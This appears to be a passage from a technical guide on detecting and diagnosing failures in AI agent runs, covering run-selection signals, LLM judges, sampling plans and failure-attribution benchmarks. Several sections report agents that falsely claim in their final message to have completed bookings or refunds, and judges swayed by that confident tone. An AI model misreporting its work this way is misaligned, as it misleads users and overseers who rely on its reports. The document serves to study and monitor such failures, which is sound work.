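The exact wording of the rule in step 2 matters. Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with human graders on the assistant tasks. In 62 of them, the disagreement was over how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed.

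For the invented Lisbon run, the procedure gives the following.

| What the agent wrote | Record to fetch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the code" | The booking tool's full response | Supported |
| "The flight is booked" | The booking database, after the payment deadline | Contradicted |
| "The code confirms the booking" | The status line in the full response | Contradicted: the status was "held" |

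The contradicted claim about the code is the one worth pursuing, because it leads back to the shortened tool response in step 6.

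## Choosing which runs to read

At Sauron's cost of about $3 a run, checking every run against its trace and final state would cost the invented travel company about $6,000 a week for its 2,000 bookings, with nine-tenths of that spent on runs with nothing wrong. The reviewer therefore needs a cheaper way to choose which runs to read closely. Searching the logs for errors is the easiest method, but it selects many successful runs and misses many failed ones.

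### Errors and failures are different sets

Agents recover from a large share of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that operate browsers and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every annotation. In one run, the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field, noticed at the next step, and reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

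The agents corrected 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help, typically within two or three steps. On the same set of desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the mistake, so a search for phrases like "I made an error" would miss them.

For the 727 runs that contained at least one error, Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with the final result.

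| Errors the agent recovered from | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

A fifth of the runs in which the agent fixed none of its errors still succeeded. Two-fifths of the runs in which it fixed every error failed, perhaps because it ran out of steps or made a mistake nobody annotated. The annotators also counted mistakes that a log wouldn't show as errors, since a browser raises no error message when an agent types in the wrong box.

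Silent failures add to the mismatch. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and a program checks the resulting database. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action, such as a refund, although the run had failed the database check. The share was 45% for airline tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Because telecom was the only domain with such a check, it is hard to know whether the check explains the lower share.

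### What each signal catches

The harness already records most of the signals a reviewer could use to select runs.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | Any failure the success rule covers, silent or not | Runs with no label yet, and right results reached in a wrong way |
| User correction | Failures the user noticed and mentioned | Failures nobody noticed, and users who gave up |
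| Tool error | Broken tools and malformed calls | Failures without an error message |
| Run length | Agents that struggle, or that stop early | Failures of ordinary length |
| Cost | Runaway runs and waste | Cheap failures, such as the Lisbon run |
| Repeated actions | Loops | Agents that stop too soon |
| Distance from known good runs | Unusual behaviour, including failures nobody has thought to list | Failures that look normal |
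| LLM judge's verdict | Failures whose evidence the judge can read | Failures visible only elsewhere, and confident false claims |

Outcome labels are the best of these where they exist. The travel company's match against its booking database would identify all 200 failed runs. But the match comes late, and many agents do work that no database can check. Outcome labels can also miss runs that reach a good outcome through a bad process. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of reported successes on an earlier version of the benchmark contained procedural violations, such as a skipped policy check.

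Users often correct an agent when they are watching it work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, divides this pushback into corrections of the agent's approach, rejections of its work and reports that something is broken. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 such sessions and found that 91% of the visible resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. However, they counted only problems that drew visible pushback, so their data can't show how many went unnoticed, as when a traveller wrongly believes an agent has booked a flight.

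Tool errors and loops are easy to detect but common. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that watches coding agents in production. It detected tool-call failures in 14.0% of about 42,800 runs, loops in 5.2% and some kind of misbehaviour in 29.2%. A reviewer that read every flagged run would still have to read nearly a third of all runs, including some in which the agent recovered.

Run length means different things on different tasks. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites research in which longer and more variable coding runs failed more often. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that failed runs were shorter among 376 runs on another set of coding tasks. A reviewer should check whether longer or shorter runs fail more often in its own data before it sorts them by length.

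### The SILENT-Bench experiment

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares many of these signals on the same runs. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, acted as an airline and retail agent in τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, while another model played the customer. The detection test used 660 runs from the paper's benchmark, SILENT-Bench, and only 64 of them succeeded. In most of the failures, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human when it could still have achieved the goal.

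None of the detectors received failure labels. Those that needed a picture of normal work took it from the 64 successes, and left each success out of the reference when scoring it. The text detector turned the agent's messages into a vector and measured its distance from the average successful run. The internal detector did something similar with activations, the numbers inside the model at the moment before each action. If $h_t$ is the list of $d$ activations at step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations over successful runs, the step's score is

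$$z_t = \frac{\lVert (h_t - \mu)/\sigma \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The run's score is its largest $z_t$, so one very unusual step is enough to flag it.

The results below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
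| Run length (text) | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Zero-shot judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Internal activations did best, clearly beating run length and text similarity. Their lead over a plain step count is less impressive because it comes from the retail tasks, and on airline tasks the two are almost level. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures without any tool error, drawn from a slightly different pool of runs, the internal detector's score fell to 0.624. A company that rents its model through an outside provider usually can't read the activations.

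The signals that take less compute were unstable. Text similarity scored 0.805 on an earlier set of runs in which GPT-4o played the customer, but 0.547 when a different model did. A detector for repeated actions reached 0.670, but its count of repeated tool calls was zero in almost three-quarters of the failures, because an agent that gives up early has no time to loop. Step count may not work as well on other sets of runs either. Zhao and colleagues found that run size carried little information on the τ-bench runs in CatchBench, where none of their detectors reached 0.70.

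The zero-shot judge, Mistral-Small-24B, received instructions but no examples. It read each full transcript and rated the chance of failure from 0 to 100. It gave 640 of the 660 runs a score of 100, including all 64 successes. Naagarajan and Streif then used the probability the model assigned to a "failed" verdict, which varied more, and obtained the 0.433 in the table. The 95% interval is 0.358 to 0.501, so the judge did no better than chance.

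The paper attributes this more to missing evidence than to the prompt. Success in τ-bench depends on the final state of the database, which the judge couldn't see, and a successful run may end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The paper also notes that testing one small judge with one prompt doesn't show how well judges in general can do.

### Results with stronger judges

Advani tested how well five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model o3-mini, could separate false claims of success from real successes in tau2-bench, using five different prompts. Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.640, with the agent's closing message removed from the transcript. It scored 0.632 when given the complete task specification. The judges seemed to respond to tone, since they rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as worse than runs in which it falsely claimed success.

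Judges of phone-operating agents make a related mistake. In a case from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the user asked for the cheapest flight from Hong Kong to London. The agent opened a results page with the right cities and date but never identified the cheapest flight, and every judge passed the run.

In Advani's study, a simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It needs labelled failures, and its AUROC dropped to roughly 0.7 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Between 50 and 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the AUROC back to around 0.8.

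Advani's best-known comparison is less convincing. When each method flags one run in ten, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the judge catches 13%. But the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier and about 45% of those used to test the judge. Even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of the false successes in its test set by flagging one run in ten.

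More recent judges that can search the record with tools look considerably better. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 528 recordings of computer work, chosen because three other models often misjudged them. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 90.0% of the bad runs and accepted 71.8% of the good ones, averaging 80.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 76.0%. These numbers aren't comparable with the AUROC values above. The task is also different, because people made the recordings and a bad run is a competent recording paired with a slightly different request, so the screenshots usually contain the evidence a judge needs. These results and the success of Sauron, which could compare the trace with the final state, suggest that access to evidence matters at least as much as the strength of the model.

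A judge's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the clean runs just as often, because it saw the same text in both.

### Why many flags are false

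Suppose the travel company's match against the database won't be ready for another month, and a detector has to select runs in the meantime. The detector flags 70% of the 200 failed runs (140) and 10% of the 1,800 good ones (180), so 44% of the 320 flagged runs are failures.

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of runs fail, the share of flags that are real is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{catch rate} \times \pi}{\text{catch rate} \times \pi + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-\pi)}$$

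The false-alarm rate matters so much because there are nine good runs for every failed one. The next table applies Lù and colleagues' results for two judges to the same invented week. It generously assumes that these results would carry over to bookings.

| Detector | Failures flagged | Good runs flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 140 | 180 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 180 | 508 | 26% |
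| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole run in one prompt | 123 | 112 | 52% |

GPT-5.5 has higher average accuracy than Qwen, a much smaller open model, but it would give the reviewer almost three times as many runs to read. Whether the extra 57 failures justify the additional reading depends on how much effort reading takes and how serious a missed failure would be.

A 44% hit rate is still useful, because reading 320 runs at random would turn up about 32 failures instead of 140. The detector is harder to use when failures are rare, because a larger share of its flags are false. If only 1% of the 2,000 runs failed, the invented detector would flag 14 failures and 198 good runs, so 7% of the flagged runs would be failures. Naagarajan and Streif calculate similar figures for a detector that combines their signals: 25% when 5% of runs fail, and 6% when 1% do. They recommend using such a detector to rank runs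 for review and setting the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle.

The 60 failures that the detector misses are a separate problem because they are unlikely to be a random sample. If a held booking produces an ordinary number of steps, no error and a confident final message, the detector could miss every run like the Lisbon one.

### Sentry's nightly routine

Sentry's *Automated agent triage with Agent Tracing and Claude Routines* describes a deployed example. Sentry sells software for monitoring applications and is describing its own use of its product. Every morning, a scheduled Claude job goes through around 800 of the previous night's conversations with Seer, Sentry's agent for diagnosing and fixing errors.

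According to the company, the job first counts conversations and the errors in each tool. It then looks at examples of the tool errors and samples complete conversations, with and without errors, to judge whether Seer's verdict follows from its reasoning. It consults Seer's code for context, writes a report, and files tickets for problems that the team isn't already tracking. Its instructions include checking some apparently successful conversations a second time, since a conversation can finish without a tool error and still reach the wrong conclusion.

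In one published report, 83 of 400 sampled conversations (about 21%) had at least one tool error, but the agent, Seer, had mostly corrected these itself by retrying. A reviewer that treated every tool error as a failure would have greatly overstated the problem. The errors were still worth reading, because an agent can recover from an error without removing its cause. Seer had been guessing the names of code repositories, and the team fixed this by supplying the name. Duan and colleagues paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run, and in 200 of the 613 pairs both errors were of the same type.

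The account gives less evidence that the check on successes works. According to the report, a spot check of "several conversations" found no problems with Seer's verdicts. If one in twenty conversations that looked good had actually failed, a check of ten would miss every failure about 60% of the time. Sentry doesn't report how many failures the routine missed.

### A sampling plan

A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by reading a mix of flagged runs, apparent successes and random runs. Suppose the travel company can closely read 400 runs, looking up each booking individually, and all 1,680 unflagged runs look like successes. The expected results are as follows.

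| Group | Runs in group | Runs read | Runs each one represents | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 160 | 2 | 70 |
| Apparent successes | 1,680 | 140 | 12 | 5 |
| Random, from the whole week | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The fourth column is essential for any estimate. The first two groups contain 75 failures in 300 readings, which looks like a failure rate of 25%. Multiplying each failure by the number of runs it represents gives 140 + 60 = 200 failures, or the true rate of 10%. After this correction, unflagged failures make up 30% of the total, though they are only 5 of the 75 failures that the reviewer read. The estimate of 60 is rough, because another sample could easily contain two or eight unflagged failures instead of five.

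Each group protects against a different bias:

- Without flagged runs, the reviewer sees too few failures to tell one kind from another. Three hundred random readings would contain about 30.
- Without apparent successes, silent failures disappear from view, and the reviewer concludes that the agent's problems are mostly the noisy ones. It also has nothing to compare the failures with, so it may blame something that is just as common in good runs.
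- Without random runs, the estimate depends on the detector and can shift whenever someone adjusts it. In practice, some runs also belong to neither of the other groups, such as those the traveller abandoned halfway.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this plan for 6,864 runs. For each combination of model and harness, the researchers drew 20 fully successful runs and 60 others, and recorded every run's group and probability of selection. They added 620 successful runs that had the same task and model as a failed run but a different harness, which makes the comparison with failures more direct. The travel company could match each failed booking with a successful one for the same route and a similar request.

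The reviewer should draw a fresh sample whenever the agent changes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that judges accepted more of the failed code changes as the coding agents became more capable. Correcting a judge's results with error rates measured on the previous version raised the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. A detector that caught 70% of last month's failures may catch far fewer after an upgrade, and the reviewer can detect the drop only by checking new runs, including some the detector did not flag.

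## Locating the step that caused a failure

After finding the failed runs, the reviewer has to identify the step that caused each failure or, in a system of several agents, the agent responsible. This is called failure attribution. People can do this, but slowly. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failures. Their three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

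### More than one step can count as the cause

Part of the difficulty comes from the question itself. In another invented run, a traveller asks the booking agent for a flight from Manchester to Lisbon on 12 June and a hotel room for that night, and wants to pay for the flight with a voucher.

| Step | What happens | Its part in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searches for flights to London, notices the wrong city and starts again | First mistake, soon corrected |
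| 2 | It searches for Lisbon flights on 21 June | The mistake behind the failure |
| 3 | It places a free hold on the cheapest one | Still reversible |
| 4 | It pays with the traveller's only voucher, which the airline won't refund | Failure is now unavoidable |
| 5 | The hotel tool rejects a room for 12 June because the traveller arrives on the 21st | The error becomes visible |
| 6 | The agent apologises and hands the case to a person | Last step |

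Huo and colleagues distinguish why an agent failed from when the failure became inevitable. Here, the agent failed because of step 2, and the failure became inevitable at step 4. A search for error messages would lead to step 5, and a search for the first mistake would lead to step 1, but neither step explains the failure.

Zhang and colleagues define the cause by what would happen if someone corrected it. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ replaced by a correct action, and with the later steps adjusted to follow from it. Then

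$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

This equals 1 only when the original run fails and the corrected one succeeds. A mistake whose correction has this effect is a decisive error, and if a run has several, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure. Either correcting the date at step 2 or stopping before the payment at step 4 would have saved the booking, so the mistake at step 2 counts as the cause.

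Under the definition, later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes step 1 decisive as well, because the date would then also be correct. Annotators presumably don't read it that way, but they still have to imagine how the rest of the run would have gone, and two careful people can imagine it differently.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover, which rules out step 1 and selects step 2. In one real trace, from Who&When, the step labeled as the cause was one from which the coordinating agent recovered by switching from its web browser to its file reader. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path.

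For SILENT-Bench, Naagarajan and Streif use a third definition of the step that caused a failure: the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer reach the goal. A program looks for this change, which in the example is the payment at step 4.

Both definitions are useful, since step 2 shows which mistake to prevent and step 4 shows where a last check on the date would have limited the damage. A reviewer should therefore state which definition it used, or report both steps.

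None of them fits the original Lisbon run very well. Zhang and colleagues attribute every mistake to an agent, but the harness caused this failure by cutting off the status line at step 6. A method that has to name an agent will probably choose step 7, where the model wrote that the code confirmed the booking. AgentRx sorts causes into nine categories. The nearest is "misinterpretation of tool output", which would also attribute the error to the agent, even though it never received the status line.

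### Three ways to read a failed run

The simplest method is to give a language model the log and ask. Zhang and colleagues tried this in three ways with GPT-4o:

- **All at once.** The model receives the task and the whole log, and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model receives the log one step at a time and decides after each whether a mistake has occurred. It stops at the first yes.
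- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and so on until one step remains. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions.

The accuracies below are averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task. The token counts are for the long logs only.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per long log |
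|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |

The two figures that later papers often quote, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods, and the second is barely better than guessing. A model that reads the whole log at once can compare the agents with one another but tends to miss the exact step when the log is long. Reading one step at a time helps the model focus, but it must judge each step before seeing the consequences. In the invented run, it might well stop at the harmless search for London.

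Zhang and colleagues also combined the two, using the whole log to pick the responsible agent and then going step by step through that agent's actions. On the long logs, this raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% and used 149,177 tokens per log. Accuracy fell close to zero for all three basic methods on logs of 93 steps or more.

Some of this weakness came from the prompt. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the all-at-once test on the long logs, with the correct answers supplied, but numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the guidance the human annotators had followed. GPT-4o's step accuracy rose from 6% to 24%. Both changes take almost no effort, so any reviewer should make them.

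Models did equally poorly on a second benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of 148 long traces with errors marked by people. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. TRAIL is a different task, because most of its traces contain several errors (about four on average, by Naagarajan and Streif's count) and none has a single decisive step to find.

### Scores for current models

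Newer models do much better on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by prompting alone. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
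| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The best models now find the labelled step in about half of the short logs and somewhat over a third of the long ones. The test sets contain only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's 39.3% on the long logs means 11 right out of 28, with a 95% interval from roughly 24% to 58%. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so some of these models may have been trained on its labels.

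The scores are low partly because some of the labels are uncertain. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When failures and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the system had made several separate attempts at the task within one run, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents had both contributed to the failure, as when a coordinator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, there was no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Even a perfect reader would score below 100% on this benchmark, but it's hard to say how far below.

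### Checking each step against explicit rules

AgentRx gives the model more information than the log alone. After converting the trace, it generates constraints, which are rules a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tools' specifications and the company's policy and apply to every run. Others come from the task and the steps so far. For example, a constraint might require a number the agent reports to match the number a tool returned.

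Each constraint $C$ has a guard $G_C$, which determines whether the rule applies at step $k$, and an assertion $\Phi_C$, which tests it:

$$\text{EVAL}_C(k) = \begin{cases} \text{skip} & \text{if } G_C = 0 \text{ at step } k \\ (\Phi_C,\ \text{evidence}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

AgentRx uses a program to check exact conditions and a language model to check those that need interpretation. It records each violation in a validation log, with its step number and evidence. A judge then uses the trace, the log, and a checklist of yes/no questions for each category of failure to identify the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. The judge may dismiss a violation that the context excuses, or find the evidence inconclusive.

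For the booking agent, one constraint might have the guard "the final answer says that a flight is booked" and the assertion "the latest booking response has the status *ticketed*". In the Lisbon run, the program would not find that status in the text that reached the model. It would report a violation, with the shortened response as evidence, which points to the harness more directly than the agent's closing message does.

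Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improved step localisation by an average of 75% over earlier methods on a benchmark of 170 failed runs. This appears to be a relative gain, so it could mean an improvement from 20% to 35% or from 40% to 70%. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports a gain of 23.6 percentage points over plain prompting on a smaller set of 115 runs.

The validation log would be useful even if it didn't improve the score, because a person can check a listed violation against its evidence much faster than they can check a bare verdict of "step 14". Its weakness is that it can only list violations of constraints that a person or model has specified. Runs also tend to violate more than one constraint. In 44 failed runs by Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, the annotators marked 295 failures, or almost seven per run, and the judge still has to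 decide which of them mattered.

### Replaying the run with a change

A reader that names step 2 as the cause of a failure has only proposed a hypothesis. Ma and colleagues built DoVer ("do-then-verify") to test such hypotheses by rerunning the agents.

1. DoVer splits the log into trials, each of which starts when the system makes a new plan. This deals with runs that contain several separate attempts.
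2. For each trial, a language model names a suspected step and agent, with a reason.
3. A model turns the suspicion into an edit, either to the coordinator's plan or to an instruction it sent to another agent.
4. DoVer restores the run to the point just before the suspected step, makes the edit, lets the agents carry on from there and compares the result with the original.

Success after the edit supports the hypothesis, and failure counts against it if the agents followed the edit. With Magentic-One, DoVer turned 18% of failed trials into successes on one set of web-research tasks and 28% on another. With a different agent framework, it recovered 49% of failed trials on a set of maths problems. DoVer supported or refuted between 30% and 60% of the hypotheses and left the rest unresolved.

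DoVer edits only messages and plans, so it can't give an agent an ability it lacks. If the browsing agent has no way to search within a page, a clearer instruction won't help, and the test can't confirm that the missing tool was the cause. DoVer also doesn't identify a single cause. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same run, and they concluded that searching for the one step that caused a failure is often ill-posed.

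Success after an edit is also not proof that the edited step caused the failure. If DoVer's edit tells the booking agent "the date is 12 June, not 21 June", it both corrects the suspected mistake and gives the agent part of the solution. A hint like that can make a run succeed even if nothing had gone wrong at the edited step.

### Models trained to find the step

Labeling failures by hand is expensive, so some researchers produce failures whose cause they already know. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a pipeline that replays failed runs with corrections and injects faults into others. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the results beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Its feedback also improved the performance of two existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%, which is more persuasive because those gains don't depend on anyone's labels.

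Another kind of training requires access to the model's internals. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of small open models as they processed each step of a Who&When log. On the short logs, the probe for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model found the labelled step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best of three methods of prompting the same model. They concluded that the model's activations contain much more information about the failure than its answers do. But the probe was trained on other labelled logs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned what labelled steps usually look like or where in a log they usually occur. Two audits published in 2026 suggest that this is a serious problem across the field.

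### A high score without a comparison between steps

Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, tests whether a judge can find the step at which researchers injected an error into an agent's run. They added an instruction to the agent's prompt at that step to make it err, then let the run continue. Because they chose the faulty step, they already know the correct answer, so the benchmark can be far larger than Who&When, with 6,257 text runs from eight agent systems.

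A judge has to compare steps to recognise most real mistakes. For example, an agent in a text game about household chores reasons that "the book has been accounted for" and goes to put it down. This is wrong only because the agent opened the drawer one step earlier and found no book. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested whether a program could score well without comparing any steps.

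They trained a classifier on word frequencies. It scores each step $x_t$ alone, without the task or any other step, and picks the highest score:

$$\hat{Y} = \arg\max_{1 \le t \le T} s(x_t, t, T)$$

Here $t$ is the step's position and $T$ is the length of the run. Two of the eight text systems record the agent's reasoning. In one, ALFAgent, which plays the household game, the classifier found the injected error in all 311 runs. In the other, smolagents, it found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs from the reasoning text alone. Three much more capable judges, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, received instructions but no training and scored between 56.3% and 58.8% on ALFAgent.

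A second clue in ALFAgent reveals which step contains the error. The steps after the injected error have no reasoning, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao fine-tuned four judges on ALFAgent's labels, and all of them scored at least 99.7%. They then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text about the task, without changing the error. The fine-tuned judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4 points and Sonnet 5's by 9.

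The untrained judges scored lower in the audit, but whatever method they used didn't depend on that accident of the benchmark. Xu and Gao add that their tests can't show exactly what the word classifier detects. It may detect traces of the injection, or the agent may state some mistakes so plainly that they can be spotted without comparing steps. In one run, the agent reasons that a CD will do in place of a mobile phone, which any reader would find odd without seeing another step.

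The results on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced themselves, are more relevant to a company's logs.

| Method | Injected errors | Natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 perform equally well overall, but GPT-4.1 does much better on natural failures. All the failures in the invented travel company's logs are natural, so the company could choose the wrong judge if it relied on a benchmark with mostly injected errors. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 55 natural failures, and they came mostly from a different kind of task.

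### A decisive step that may not exist

In the second audit, Naagarajan and Streif examine where in a run the step labeled as the cause of failure falls. A rule that always names the last step is right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three of the five sets of failed runs in SILENT-Bench, and 41% and 15% of the time on the other two.

The rule works so well because of how the benchmark handles omissions, which are failures where the agent gives up while it could still have reached the goal. No step in an omission makes failure unavoidable, so a benchmark that requires a label for every run has to choose one by convention. SILENT-Bench uses the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures by one small model and found that only 66 (11%) had a step after which the goal was out of reach. On failures confirmed to have such a step,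 the fixed rules did little better than chance.

They propose to score a method by its positional lift:

$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}$$

$\text{Acc}(f)$ is the method's step accuracy, and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best of three rules that always name the first, the middle or the last step. To be fair to the method, the paper chooses the rule on a random half of the runs, measures its accuracy on the other half, and repeats this over many splits. On the airline runs where "always last" scores 0.88, the paper's own method, which picks the step with the most unusual internal activations, scores 0.53. Its lift is therefore −0.35, even though its accuracy looks respectable next to the Who&When results.

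This correction counts less against current models on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right in about 16% of that benchmark's short logs, and always naming the last is right in about 12% of the long ones. The best scores in Zheng and colleagues' table beat those rules by about 36 and 27 percentage points, respectively. The estimate is rough because the rules' scores come from the full benchmark and the models' scores from part of it, but position alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps. On the long logs, however, the best of Zhang and colleagues' three basic methods scored 8.8% with GPT-4o, which is below the always-last rule.

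A low lift doesn't always mean that a judge has misread the run. One judge, Mistral-Small-24B, was right on only 41% of one airline set, mostly because it looked for an early root cause. Its accuracy rose to 85% when Naagarajan and Streif told it that the give-up point counts as the decisive step of an omission, though the early root cause is arguably more useful to know.

The 11% figure shouldn't be applied to other agents either. Replay confirmed a decisive step in 63% of GPT-4.1's retail failures and 87% of its telecom failures on the newer tau2-bench, but in 8% of another model's failures on a set of coding tasks. There is a decisive step to find when an agent acts wrongly, but usually not when it stops early.

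The failure in the Lisbon run was an omission. When the agent wrote its final answer, the payment deadline was still half an hour away, and nothing it had done had made the ticket unavailable. A reviewer that must always name a decisive step would have to invent one here. It should be able to report that no step made the failure unavoidable, and say what the agent left undone.

### When a claim about the cause needs a rerun

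Most of the methods above infer a cause from a finished log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this isn't enough to show that something earlier in a run caused the agent to fail. A log can show that an event came before the failure, but not whether the failure would have happened anyway. They want researchers to stop the run at the point in question, change only the suspect part of the history, and let the same agent continue from the same state. They would also accept a method that only reads logs if someone has measured its accuracy on a representative set of failures whose causes such reruns had confirmed.

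The proposed edits include repairing an earlier error, attributing the same text to a different source (a user instead of a tool, for example), replacing the history with inert text of equal length, and inserting an error where none occurred. The edited reruns also need to be compared with unedited ones, because the model chooses its words partly at random and may succeed without any edit. If the hypothetical booking agent succeeds on one in five unedited reruns of a task it originally failed, then two successes in ten edited reruns show no improvement.

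Reruns can also mislead when a saved state is incomplete in a way that is hard to detect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved copies of a simulated environment at 24 points, in tasks whose tools fail at random, and continued each task with a fixed script in place of a model. Each restored copy had the same digital fingerprint as the saved state. Even so, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls would fail. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault. Saving the missing position removed every difference from the original runs.

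The script kept retrying until it succeeded, so the final outcome never changed, and the experiment doesn't show that a real agent would have behaved differently. It does show that a team should compare a restored run with the original before drawing conclusions from an edit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that none of the earlier replay methods they examined, including DoVer, reports such a comparison.

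Companies that rent a model through an outside provider may also be unable to repeat a run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent a few requests to a hosted model with identical text and the same random seed, and none of the four comparable responses matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. Four is a tiny sample, but without exact repetition a team has to run each version several times and compare success rates. If the travel company tested one suspected step in each of 200 failures, with five edited and five unedited reruns for each, it would need 2,000 runs, as many as the agent makes in a week.

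Some runs also can't be repaired partway through. In the voucher example, someone could correct the date in the agent's history just after step 4, but the voucher would still be gone, and the agent would continue with a history that contradicts the database. The rerun therefore has to start before the payment. With live airlines, it also needs simulated tools, because otherwise each rerun could buy real tickets.

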